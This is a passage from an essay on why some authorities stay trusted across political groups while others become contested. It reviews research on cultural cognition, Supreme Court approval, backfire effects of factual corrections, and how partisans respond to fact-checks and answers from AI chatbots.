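People were much more likely to accept the author as an expert if the author agreed with them. The study compared "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action, with "hierarchical individualists", who accept social rank and dislike regulation. When the author warned about global warming, the egalitarian communitarians were more than 60 percentage points more likely than the other group to accept the author as an expert. When the same author, with the same credentials, played down the risk, the hierarchical individualists were the more likely group to accept the author. The pattern held for the other two subjects. Each side could keep its opinion without rejecting science, by not counting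 the scientists who disagreed as experts.

This need not be irrational. Someone with good grounds for thinking the planet is warming may reasonably doubt the competence of a scientist who says it is not. The experiment cannot distinguish this kind of inference from group loyalty. Researchers also disagree about what happens when people learn what most scientists think. Kahan's theory predicts that the groups will move further apart, but van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that this prediction has largely failed.

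The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term *boundary-work* for efforts to distinguish science from everything else in order to win or defend authority. In a 1983 paper, he showed that the Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science differently depending on his rival. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observation when he competed with the clergy for public influence, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he competed with engineers. Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete, and each excluded the rival in question from science.

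Gauchat describes conservative think tanks and media as doing boundary-work of their own. He said in Live Science's *Conservatives Losing Trust in Science, Study Finds* that being a conservative partly means "looking for alternatives for mainstream ideas and bases of knowledge". He also found that conservatives were far more likely than others to define science as knowledge that should conform to common sense and religious tradition. Two people who tell a pollster that they trust science may therefore mean different things by "science".

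### A constitution and the people who read it

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution, on the right to bear arms, is 27 words long. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court divided five to four over whether it protects a person's right to own a gun for self-defence. Antonin Scalia, for the majority, and John Paul Stevens, in the main dissent, both argued from the amendment's wording and history, and neither proposed to set it aside. The two opinions had larger factions behind them. Originalists hold that judges should apply the meaning a provision had when it was adopted, while their opponents think its application should develop as society changes.

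Unlike Luther's and Zwingli's followers, who could form separate churches, Americans who lose a constitutional case cannot set up another Supreme Court. The majority's ruling binds them until a later Court overturns it. But they can try to change who sits on the Court, so fights over interpretation have become fights over appointments. The Senate confirmed Scalia 98 to 0 in 1986 and Amy Coney Barrett 52 to 48 in 2020, with no Democrat voting for her.

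Opinion of the US Supreme Court now divides sharply by party. Conway (2026), in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*, reports that 71% of Republicans, 36% of independents and 19% of Democrats approved of how the Court was doing its job in early September. In early 2025 the figures were 84%, 46% and 19%. The gap between the parties shrank from 65 points to 52 only because Republican approval fell, while Democratic approval did not change.

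Overall ratings of the Supreme Court vary by pollster, but all are low. Marquette found that 43% of adults approve. *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026) reports that 34% approve and 61% disapprove in Gallup's polling, which ties Gallup's record for disapproval. Gallup's *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in the judicial branch is also at or near its historical low.

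The parties even differ about what the Court has done. In the Marquette poll, 75% of Democrats but 46% of Republicans said it had ruled for the Trump administration often or fairly often during the president's second term. Anyone could count the rulings, which are public, but "often" is vague and people may have had different cases in mind. According to YouGov's *Only 31% of Americans approve of the Supreme Court*, 45% of Americans call the Court conservative, 25% moderate and 9% liberal.

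Dislike of particular decisions cannot be the whole explanation. The legal scholar Ilya Somin points out in *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court* (2026) that most of the Court's major recent decisions have majority support, even though views of the Court itself are modestly negative. Most people want to repair the Court. Marquette found that 89% favour enforcing a strict ethics code, 79% favour limiting justices' terms and 53% favour adding justices. Adding justices would probably start another fight over control, since the party in power would choose the new members.

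### Sources that both sides still use

Millions of Americans of both parties check the same weather forecast each morning and plan around it. If the forecast is for sun and it rains, they know by evening. Few people feel that carrying an umbrella expresses their politics.

Forecasts can still become political. Before Hurricane Irma reached Florida in September 2017, conservative commentators suggested that the warnings were exaggerated. Elisa Long, Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla used smartphone location data in *Political Storms* (2020) to show that about 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. They found no such gap in earlier hurricanes. Politics can also affect institutions that study both weather and climate. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Trump administration had dismantled the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado as it shifted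 federal priorities away from climate research.

Wikipedia is a harder case because it covers subjects people fight about. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed millions of edits to articles about politics, social issues and science. They estimated editors' leanings from how much each contributed to liberal and conservative articles, and checked the method against a survey of editors. Articles edited by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those whose editors leaned the same way, especially among political articles. The mixed groups had longer arguments, but these were more constructive and relied more on Wikipedia's written policies.

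The study was observational, and editors who choose to work with opponents may be unusually patient. It also measured the quality of articles, not whether readers of both parties trust them. Elon Musk, who accuses Wikipedia of left-wing bias, had his company xAI launch a rival called Grokipedia in October 2025.

People can keep trusting one medical authority while losing trust in another. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that in surveys from April 2021 to August 2026, Americans' confidence in their own healthcare providers stayed high, while their confidence in national health institutions fell after the start of Trump's second term. This suggests that people judge someone they see in person differently from a distant agency that gives similar advice. The results are averages for the whole public, so they do not prove that Democrats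 and Republicans trust their doctors equally.

### What might keep an authority shared

Four differences between these cases could explain why some sources become contested: whether accepting the source's answer lowers people's standing in their group, whether the source leaves room for several readings, whether one side visibly controls it, and whether people find out quickly when it is wrong. These are hypotheses, and the entries below are rough judgments.

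| Source | Stakes for group identity | Room for interpretation | Visible control by one side | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture at Marburg | High | Wide | No | None |
| Climate science | High | Moderate | Disputed | Slow |
| US Supreme Court | High | Wide | Yes, in many people's eyes | Little |
| Weather forecasts | Usually low | Narrow | No | Within days |
| Wikipedia on politics | High | Moderate | Disputed, with editors from both sides | Often slow |

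Groups can split over an authority that neither side controls, as Luther and Zwingli did over the Bible. Control may instead affect what they fight over. Factions compete for seats when a few officials have the last word, as at the Supreme Court. If nobody has the last word, factions can break away, as the Protestants did, or dispute who is qualified to speak, as Americans do about climate scientists.

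Climate science is far more contested than weather forecasting, although the underlying physics is much the same. But the two differ in nearly every other respect, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Hurricane Irma is more informative. Hurricane forecasts were no vaguer than before and would be proved right or wrong just as quickly, yet people's behaviour split by party once commentators had made the warnings political. This suggests that quick feedback does not always protect trust in a source when group identity becomes involved. It might still repair that trust later, but the study did not test this.

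Wikipedia's political articles resemble the contested sources in most respects. Editors with opposing views working under common rules may have kept the articles usable by both sides, or the articles may be less widely trusted than their readership suggests. Five cases chosen because their outcomes were already known are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The causes may also lie outside the source. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that ordinary people can judge which experts to trust, but that irresponsible media, social circles divided by party and cultural cognition make many Americans less inclined to. If so, the same source could be shared in one country and contested in another.

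A chatbot answers questions of all these kinds. If the hypotheses are right, opposing groups could keep using the same chatbot for advice about a rash or a tax form while fighting over its answers about guns, much as people trust their own doctor but doubt the health agencies. They would also have an obvious reason to fight over who controls it, because each of the main chatbots belongs to a single company that can change its answers overnight. Users on X already dispute Grok's answers in public.

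Ambiguity works differently with a chatbot than with any of the older authorities, because users can ask the chatbot what it meant. Luther and Zwingli disagreed over the sentence "This is my body" and could not ask its author to explain it. A chatbot user might clear up a misunderstanding in seconds, but can also rephrase the question until the answer suits them. If two factions do this, each will have its own answer to quote.

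## Whether factual corrections backfire

When a user holds a false belief, a chatbot's accurate answer is a correction. For years many journalists and researchers feared that corrections cause a *backfire effect*, in which people believe the false claim more strongly after being corrected. If so, *w* in the weighted-average formula from the first section would be negative for the people who held the false belief, and one accurate answer given to everyone could drive two groups further apart. Most of the evidence comes from American experiments with human fact-checkers and journalists.

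### The Iraq experiment

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler named the backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005 they asked 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock Associated Press story about a speech in which George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq did have such weapons but that Saddam hid or destroyed them right before American forces arrived.

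Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected story agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed with it. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the 64% represents nine people at most.

Nyhan and Reifler did not get the Iraq result again in spring 2006, when they gave 197 students a simpler story and question. This time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no such weapons. Conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, or may have followed the Bush administration as it stopped citing weapons as the reason for it. The new wording may also have been harder to dispute.

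The same students took part in tests of two other corrections. One gave figures contradicting Bush's claim that tax cuts had increased government revenue. It backfired among conservatives, 67% of whom believed the claim after reading the correction, compared with 36% of those who did not read it. The other addressed a false claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. In fact, he only restricted federal funding for it. This correction worked on moderates and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. Results did not differ significantly between stories labeled as coming from the *New York Times* and those labeled as coming from Fox News.

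The paper found backfires in two of five experiments, counting one on a claim from a Michael Moore film that found no significant effect. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, complains that people often misread the paper as showing that all corrections are counterproductive.

### Larger tests

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), the largest search for backfire, reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrections on 52 issues, including polarized issues where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections reliably backfired. In an early version with 36 topics, only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and the effect vanished when Wood and Porter phrased the correction more simply (Poynter, 2016). Corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96%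 among moderates and 83% among conservatives (Mind Hacks, *The backfire effect is elusive*, 2018).

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested the broader fear that any evidence against people's opinions hardens those opinions. In the classic demonstration, a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, students for and against the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and each side reported becoming more convinced. Guess and Coppock updated the materials and gave each of 686 people two invented research reports. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data were inconclusive.

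Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved towards the conclusions of the reports they read. In each camp, belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after two reports that the death penalty reduced crime than after two reports that it increased crime. The camps updated in parallel and, by the study's estimates, were about 2.2 points apart after either pair of reports. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and, as corrected in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 0.23 among opponents. Mixed evidence did not detectably polarize either camp, as neither camp's attitude differed significantly between reading one report on each side and reading two inconclusive ones.

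Guess and Coppock also ran experiments on gun control, with a national sample soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and on the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. These estimates are averages, so they could conceal some individuals whose views hardened.

### How noise can look like backfire

Backfire is rare, but several teams have reported it. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviews the studies and attributes much of the reported backfire to poor measurement. Of the backfires it found, 81% came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Backfire appeared in 37% of single-question measures but only 8% of measures that combined several questions.

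A person's answers to the same question can vary from day to day even if their belief does not. Suppose someone's usual belief in a myth is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they happen to answer 1 in the first survey. A correction then lowers their belief to 2, and they answer 2 in the second survey. The correction worked, but the researcher records an increase from 1 to 2. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high answers to be followed by more typical ones. Researchers can detect it by asking a comparison group the same question twice without correcting anything.

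Regression to the mean cannot explain the Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler measured each student's belief only once and compared separate groups. The experiment was weak because it relied on a single question and 33 conservatives. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that backfires in the wider literature have appeared in subgroups, such as Republicans with high political interest, politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, and people worried about vaccine side effects, but almost never in a whole sample. Researchers who check enough subgroups will eventually find one that moved the wrong way by chance. When another researcher repeated the vaccine experiment with identical methods, the backfire did not reappear.

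Another theory was that repeating a myth to deny it makes it more familiar and so more believable. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, tested this with 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa, who judged online posts before and after the 2024 Paris Olympics. People who had seen a false claim with a fact-check were not significantly more likely to believe it later (a difference of 0.048 standard deviations), but they were slightly more likely to think that others in their country would believe it (0.125 standard deviations). If the same happens with political claims, fact-checks could make people overestimate how gullible their fellow citizens are.

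By 2020 the advice to fact-checkers had changed. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* told them that fear of backfire should not stop them from correcting false claims.

### Gains that fade

Corrections usually help a little. The meta-analysis *Fact-Checking* combined 30 tests of political fact-checks, with 20,963 participants, and found an average improvement in beliefs of *d* = 0.29. The effect was weaker for statements made in election campaigns.

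The newest dispute is about science. Chan and Albarracín pooled 245 results from 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk false scientific claims had on average failed (*d* = 0.11, not significantly different from zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. *Reply to Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) explains that the original figure compared the gain from a correction with the misinformation's remaining influence. Suppose a false article raises belief in a claim from 30 to 50 on a 100-point scale and a correction brings it down to 40. The correction has removed 10 points and 10 remain, so the measure comes out at zero. A figure near zero can therefore mean that corrections work but leave much false belief behind.

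These averages cannot show whether opposed groups moved closer together. Schaeffer and Dochow-Sondershaus (2024) list a meta-analysis of that question, *The Promise of Fact-Checking*, as work in progress.

The best evidence on the two American parties comes from the 2020 election. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 participants, using 21 false claims then in circulation and PolitiFact's published fact-checks of them. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points out of 100. Adding the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points, and no fact-check backfired. Feelings towards the politicians and groups involved changed by less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale.

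When a false claim suited Republicans, fact-checks reduced belief in it by about the same amount in both parties, so the gap between them hardly changed. When the claim suited Democrats, belief fell more among Democrats than among Republicans. That narrows the gap only if Democrats were more likely to believe the claim to begin with, and among people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check, this was true of only two of these claims. Fact-checks can therefore make both parties more accurate while leaving them as far apart as before, or further apart.

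The gains also faded. Coppock and colleagues found that 66% of the initial effect remained after at least a week and 50% after more than two weeks. They cite similar results from a ten-country study of corrections about COVID-19, in which 39% of the effect remained after two weeks. But another study, in the United States and Great Britain, found that the effects of COVID-19 corrections did not last.

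Forgetting only partly explains why the effects of corrections fade. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, Nyhan writes, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. People had seen the proof once, but Nyhan argues that politicians and media on their own side often repeat false claims that suit their views.

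### A fact-check of Donald Trump on crime

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, tested whether people would accept a correction of their own candidate during a campaign. In his speech at the 2016 Republican convention, Donald Trump had described crime as rising. The researchers randomly assigned people to read either an article about birdwatching or one of four versions of a news story about the speech. The first version reported only Trump's claims, and the second added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen over the long term. The third also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the figures, and the fourth also quoted him saying that the FBI could not be trusted.

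Participants then rated how crime had changed over the previous ten years on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a greater increase. The table gives the average answers for the 990 Clinton and Trump supporters surveyed. The Clinton averages are calculated from the study's published estimates.

| What participants read | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article about birdwatching | 3.64 | 4.17 | 0.53 |
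| Trump's claims | 3.30 | 4.17 | 0.87 |
| Claims and FBI figures | 2.70 | 3.31 | 0.61 |
| Claims, figures and Manafort's denial | 2.90 | 3.62 | 0.72 |
| Claims, figures, denial and attack on the FBI | 2.52 | 3.65 | 1.13 |

Trump's supporters accepted the correction. When the story included the FBI figures, their average fell from 4.17 to 3.31. This was a larger drop than among Clinton's supporters, although the difference between the drops could easily be chance. In a second, larger online sample, the figures lowered the averages by similar amounts, 0.97 points among Trump's supporters and 0.92 among Clinton's.

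The gap was widest among people who read Manafort's attack on the FBI. It was significantly wider than among people who read about birds, but not significantly wider than among those who read only Trump's claims. Manafort's remarks did not cancel the correction's effect on Trump's supporters, whose average stayed well below 4.17.

Trump's supporters did think less of the source. On a four-point scale, they rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics at 3.0 after reading Trump's claims alone and 2.7 after reading the fact-check. They also rated the article as slightly less accurate when it included the fact-check, whereas Clinton's supporters rated it as more accurate. People can evidently learn a fact from a source and trust the source less as a result. A chatbot that kept correcting the same side might gradually lose that side's trust, but people in this experiment received only one correction.

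A *source cue* is information about who is speaking that changes how people receive a message. The evidence is mixed on how much source cues matter for corrections. *Processing political misinformation*, which tested corrections of Trump's claims, found that who gave the explanation mattered less than expected. But Wack and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks from members of the opposing political group were more likely to backfire.

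### Agreeing on a fact without agreeing on what it means

The crime fact-check did not significantly change how favourably either side viewed Trump. In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues corrected a claim about jobs that he made in a presidential debate. Both sides' beliefs about unemployment became more accurate that night, but five days later the correction had no detectable effect on how people intended to vote. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) describe the same pattern with COVID-19 vaccines. Corrections improved people's knowledge but not their attitudes to the vaccines or their willingness to get vaccinated.

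One fact may be a small part of why someone supports a politician they have known about for years. *Fact-checking election-campaign misinformation* tested fact-checks on voters who knew little else about the candidates. Its 406 participants followed a simulated campaign between fictional candidates in an unfamiliar country. Fact-checks made the corrected candidates much less popular and caused them to lose many votes.

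Policy opinions can also change. In Guess and Coppock's minimum-wage experiment, 1,169 people watched pairs of videos that argued for or against an increase. Among opponents of an increase, watching two videos in favour raised their preferred minimum wage by about 60 cents an hour, and watching two against lowered it by about 70 cents. But these videos argued directly about a policy, whereas a fact-check usually corrects one claim and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

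People can also accept a fact and explain it in a way that suits their side. Nyhan and Reifler discuss a study by Brian Gaines and colleagues, who followed students' beliefs about the Iraq war over time. Democrats and Republicans both updated their factual beliefs fairly accurately but interpreted the facts differently. A supporter of the war could accept that American troops had found no weapons and conclude that Saddam had moved them. Gaines and colleagues called this an interpretation, while Nyhan and Reifler counted it as a false belief because the best evidence contradicted it. The 2005 experiment used a statement of this kind, so some conservatives may have agreed with it while knowing that nobody had found weapons.

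People can also agree on a fact but disagree about who or what is responsible for it. Two groups might agree that crime has fallen, for example, while one credits longer prison sentences and the other a better economy. Nyhan and colleagues found no such partisan explanations when they looked for them in the crime experiment, but Nyhan cites other studies in which people accepted facts and then assigned responsibility along party lines. An adviser that both groups believe could therefore bring them to agree that something happened, while they continue to disagree about who caused it.

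### Corrections outside an experiment

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the claim and showed a short correction to people who had agreed to take part. Outside an experiment, most people who come across a false claim never see the correction. Nyhan reports that in the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied beliefs about fraud in the 2020 election and found that even Trump's supporters changed their views when randomly assigned to see fact-checks, yet the belief in widespread fraud persisted.

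The experiments also cannot show what months of corrections from the same source would do. The effects might add up, or fade between corrections while resentment of the source grows. The experiments also do not establish how people respond to corrections written by an AI, or to a chatbot that keeps answering their objections.

Chatbots might reach people whom fact-checkers miss, because users can ask about a rumour as soon as they hear it. But according to Pew, only about 6% of American adults were using chatbots to check claims about the 2026 elections. People who are already sure a rumour is true also have little reason to check it.

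## Corrections from an AI, and what happens when it seems to take a side

In an early test, AI fact-checks did not, on average, improve people's *discernment*, the share of true headlines they believe minus the share of false ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw ChatGPT's assessment, from early 2023, of whether each one was likely to be true.

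ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. But it called only 3 of the 20 true ones true and 4 false, and was unsure about the other 13. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw its opinions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points, and when it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9. Weighted by the number of headlines of each kind, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points.

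Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. These fact-checks were always right and also described the publisher's reputation, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of accuracy than about whether people prefer a human fact-checker. The researchers also added them a year later, at reviewers' request. The researchers found little sign that the main results depended on people's attitudes to AI or on which party a headline suited.

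In another version, participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's opinion. Even when ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, those who chose to see its opinion were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not. They had probably been inclined to believe it already, and the answer did not dissuade them.

### How accuracy has changed

The ChatGPT of early 2023 could not search the web, which made recent news especially hard to check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 later models on more than 6,000 claims. The models had to match the ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which has six grades from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside help, standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Web search improved the scores moderately.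 The best score, 0.90, came after the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but those summaries included the verdicts, so the models mainly had to find the right one and copy it.

According to Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources the search-enabled models cited were generally credible, but the mix leaned left. A conservative could therefore get a correct answer and still distrust its sources.

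Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and choosing among six grades is much harder than telling true from false. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search. Its chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. They were told to cite fact-checking sites where possible, so an ordinary chatbot might do worse, especially on a story that no fact-checker has covered yet.

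### Telling people that the chatbot is against them

A more accurate chatbot may still fail to persuade people who think it favours their opponents. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which replied three times and had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

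The researchers varied only what people read beforehand. A quarter read nothing about bias, and a quarter read a general caution that AI systems are not perfectly neutral. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. Half of these people also read facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

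Among people who read nothing about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one, so the warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 23% and 28%. The 95% confidence interval for the heavy warning runs from 16% to 40%. The share of people who abandoned the belief dropped from 34% to 22%. The general caution made almost no difference, so the suggestion that ChatGPT favoured the other party is what put people off.

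The 28% may be too low. Everyone in the study had just reported holding the belief, so regression to the mean would have lowered some answers even without a conversation. That would not affect the 0.34-point difference between the warned and unwarned groups, but the difference would be a larger share of the real persuasion. If regression accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, for example, the loss would be 34%.

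The heavy warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness slightly more among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no significant differences by strength of party loyalty, dislike of the other party, prior trust in AI or self-rated knowledge of the topic. With only about 500 people in each condition, the study could have missed moderate differences.

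People who had read the heavy warning wrote more than the others and argued back more. Afterwards they were less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 standard deviations) and trusted chatbots slightly less in general (by 0.10).

### Chatbots built to lean left or right

He and colleagues built chatbots that actually leaned left or right. The left-leaning one searched outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, the right-leaning one searched Fox News, Breitbart and similar outlets, and each had instructions to reflect its side's principles. In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5. They then checked four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. The researchers never told participants that the chatbots were biased, but they showed them examples of the outlets each one used, and most participants could tell which way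 it leaned.

When the chatbot was right, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points and trust in false ones fell by 0.78. When it wrongly called true headlines false, trust in them fell by 0.96, about as much as it rose when the chatbot was right. Trust in false headlines rose by 0.45 when the chatbot called them true. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of these changes may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected.

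Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made surprisingly little difference. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when it did, but the two sets of results overlapped almost entirely. The exception was true headlines that favoured the side the participant opposed. For example, if a left-leaning chatbot confirmed a story that was good for Democrats, conservatives who saw the chatbot as far from their own views gained less trust in the story than those who saw it as closer to the middle. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no such effect. Openly partisan human fact-checkers can also correct people's false beliefs, according to *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025).

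Three differences between the studies may explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison found a substantial loss. Their participants read an explicit warning that ChatGPT might be biased against their side, which is more pointed than a list of news outlets. They were also defending opinions about economic policy, whereas people checking a headline may not mind much whether it is true. He and colleagues' chatbots cited independent fact-checkers, which may have reassured people. Neither study tested these explanations.

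In a second study, 293 people chose which chatbot to use. The left-leaning one attracted 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64% of conservatives. Before using a chatbot, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their trust in true headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters. Afterwards, conservatives trusted them less than liberals did. The difference was small, and the researchers did not test whether the gap had grown. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two groups will move closer together when both become better informed.

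### Which answers Americans see as slanted

In these experiments the researchers chose the chatbot's politics or told people what to think of them. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked people to judge ordinary chatbot answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They didn't know which model had written each answer, so their judgments reflect the text and not the company's reputation.

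Republicans and Democrats both mostly saw AI models as slanted to the left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least. Elon Musk's xAI ranked second, despite advertising its lack of bias. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok seemed the most left-leaning. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models in that round.

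Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they seemed unslanted. People may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so this alone is weak evidence that they want neutrality. Instructing the models to be neutral was a better test. People, particularly Republicans, then saw less slant, and people were more satisfied with the answers.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent ratings from 7,434 Americans. The researchers took questions that people had asked on Reddit about 20 disputed policies and collected answers from five companies' models. They also had GPT-5.4 write answers that argued for one side and answers that gave each side a short paragraph. Participants did not know where an answer came from. The table shows average approval from 0 to 1, with people grouped by their opinion on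 the policy, not by party.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| A paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative argument only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok almost equally on average, but liberals liked it more than conservatives did on abortion and less on deportation. The averages were also close because liberals liked Grok less than the other models, while conservatives liked it no more. Other models still leaned left in 2026, though The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of a *Washington Post* test.

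Each side's approval of the two-paragraph answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that argued purely for its own view. The exceptions were issues on which people objected to hearing the other side at all. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and one participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

These ratings concern questions of value, such as whether to keep the death penalty. On a question of fact, a chatbot that gives each side a paragraph can mislead people. Hall told Harrison that people might see even a plain statement of facts as biased, and planned to test this.

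### Republicans and AI fact-checkers

Republicans have reason to prefer an AI to a human fact-checker, since 70% of them said in 2019 that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Hegemann tested this idea with 1,450 Republicans in September 2025, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. Participants scrolled through an imitation of Facebook in which fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Some posts carried a correction, randomly labelled as coming from fact-checkers, other users or AI.

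Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the false posts that had no label. An AI label reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, and a fact-checker's label reduced it by 1.0 point, though the fact-checker's effect was not statistically significant. The difference between the two labels was statistically significant but tiny. These figures include comments that disagreed with the post, and the experiment did not measure belief.

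In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that AI may seem less biased to Republicans, but notes that in a 2020 study, AI labels made them more likely to share false posts. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) offers some support for the idea that AI seems less biased. In three experiments with 3,978 people, fact-checks worked even when participants knew that AI was involved, and in some cases knowing this made Republicans see less political bias in the fact-checks.

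By contrast, University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments, with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. The experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, mostly from before ChatGPT's release, and the sample was small for comparing political groups in two countries.

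The belief that machines are objective may matter more than party. In an experiment with 291 Americans, Liao, Lee and colleagues (*When an AI Says It Is False*, 2026) found that people's trust in a fact-checker depended on how much its interface reminded them of this belief. If Republicans' preference for AI rests on the same belief, it could disappear once they come to see chatbots as left-wing. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans who had read no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but it still persuaded members of both parties.

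### Whether unequal trust widens a gap

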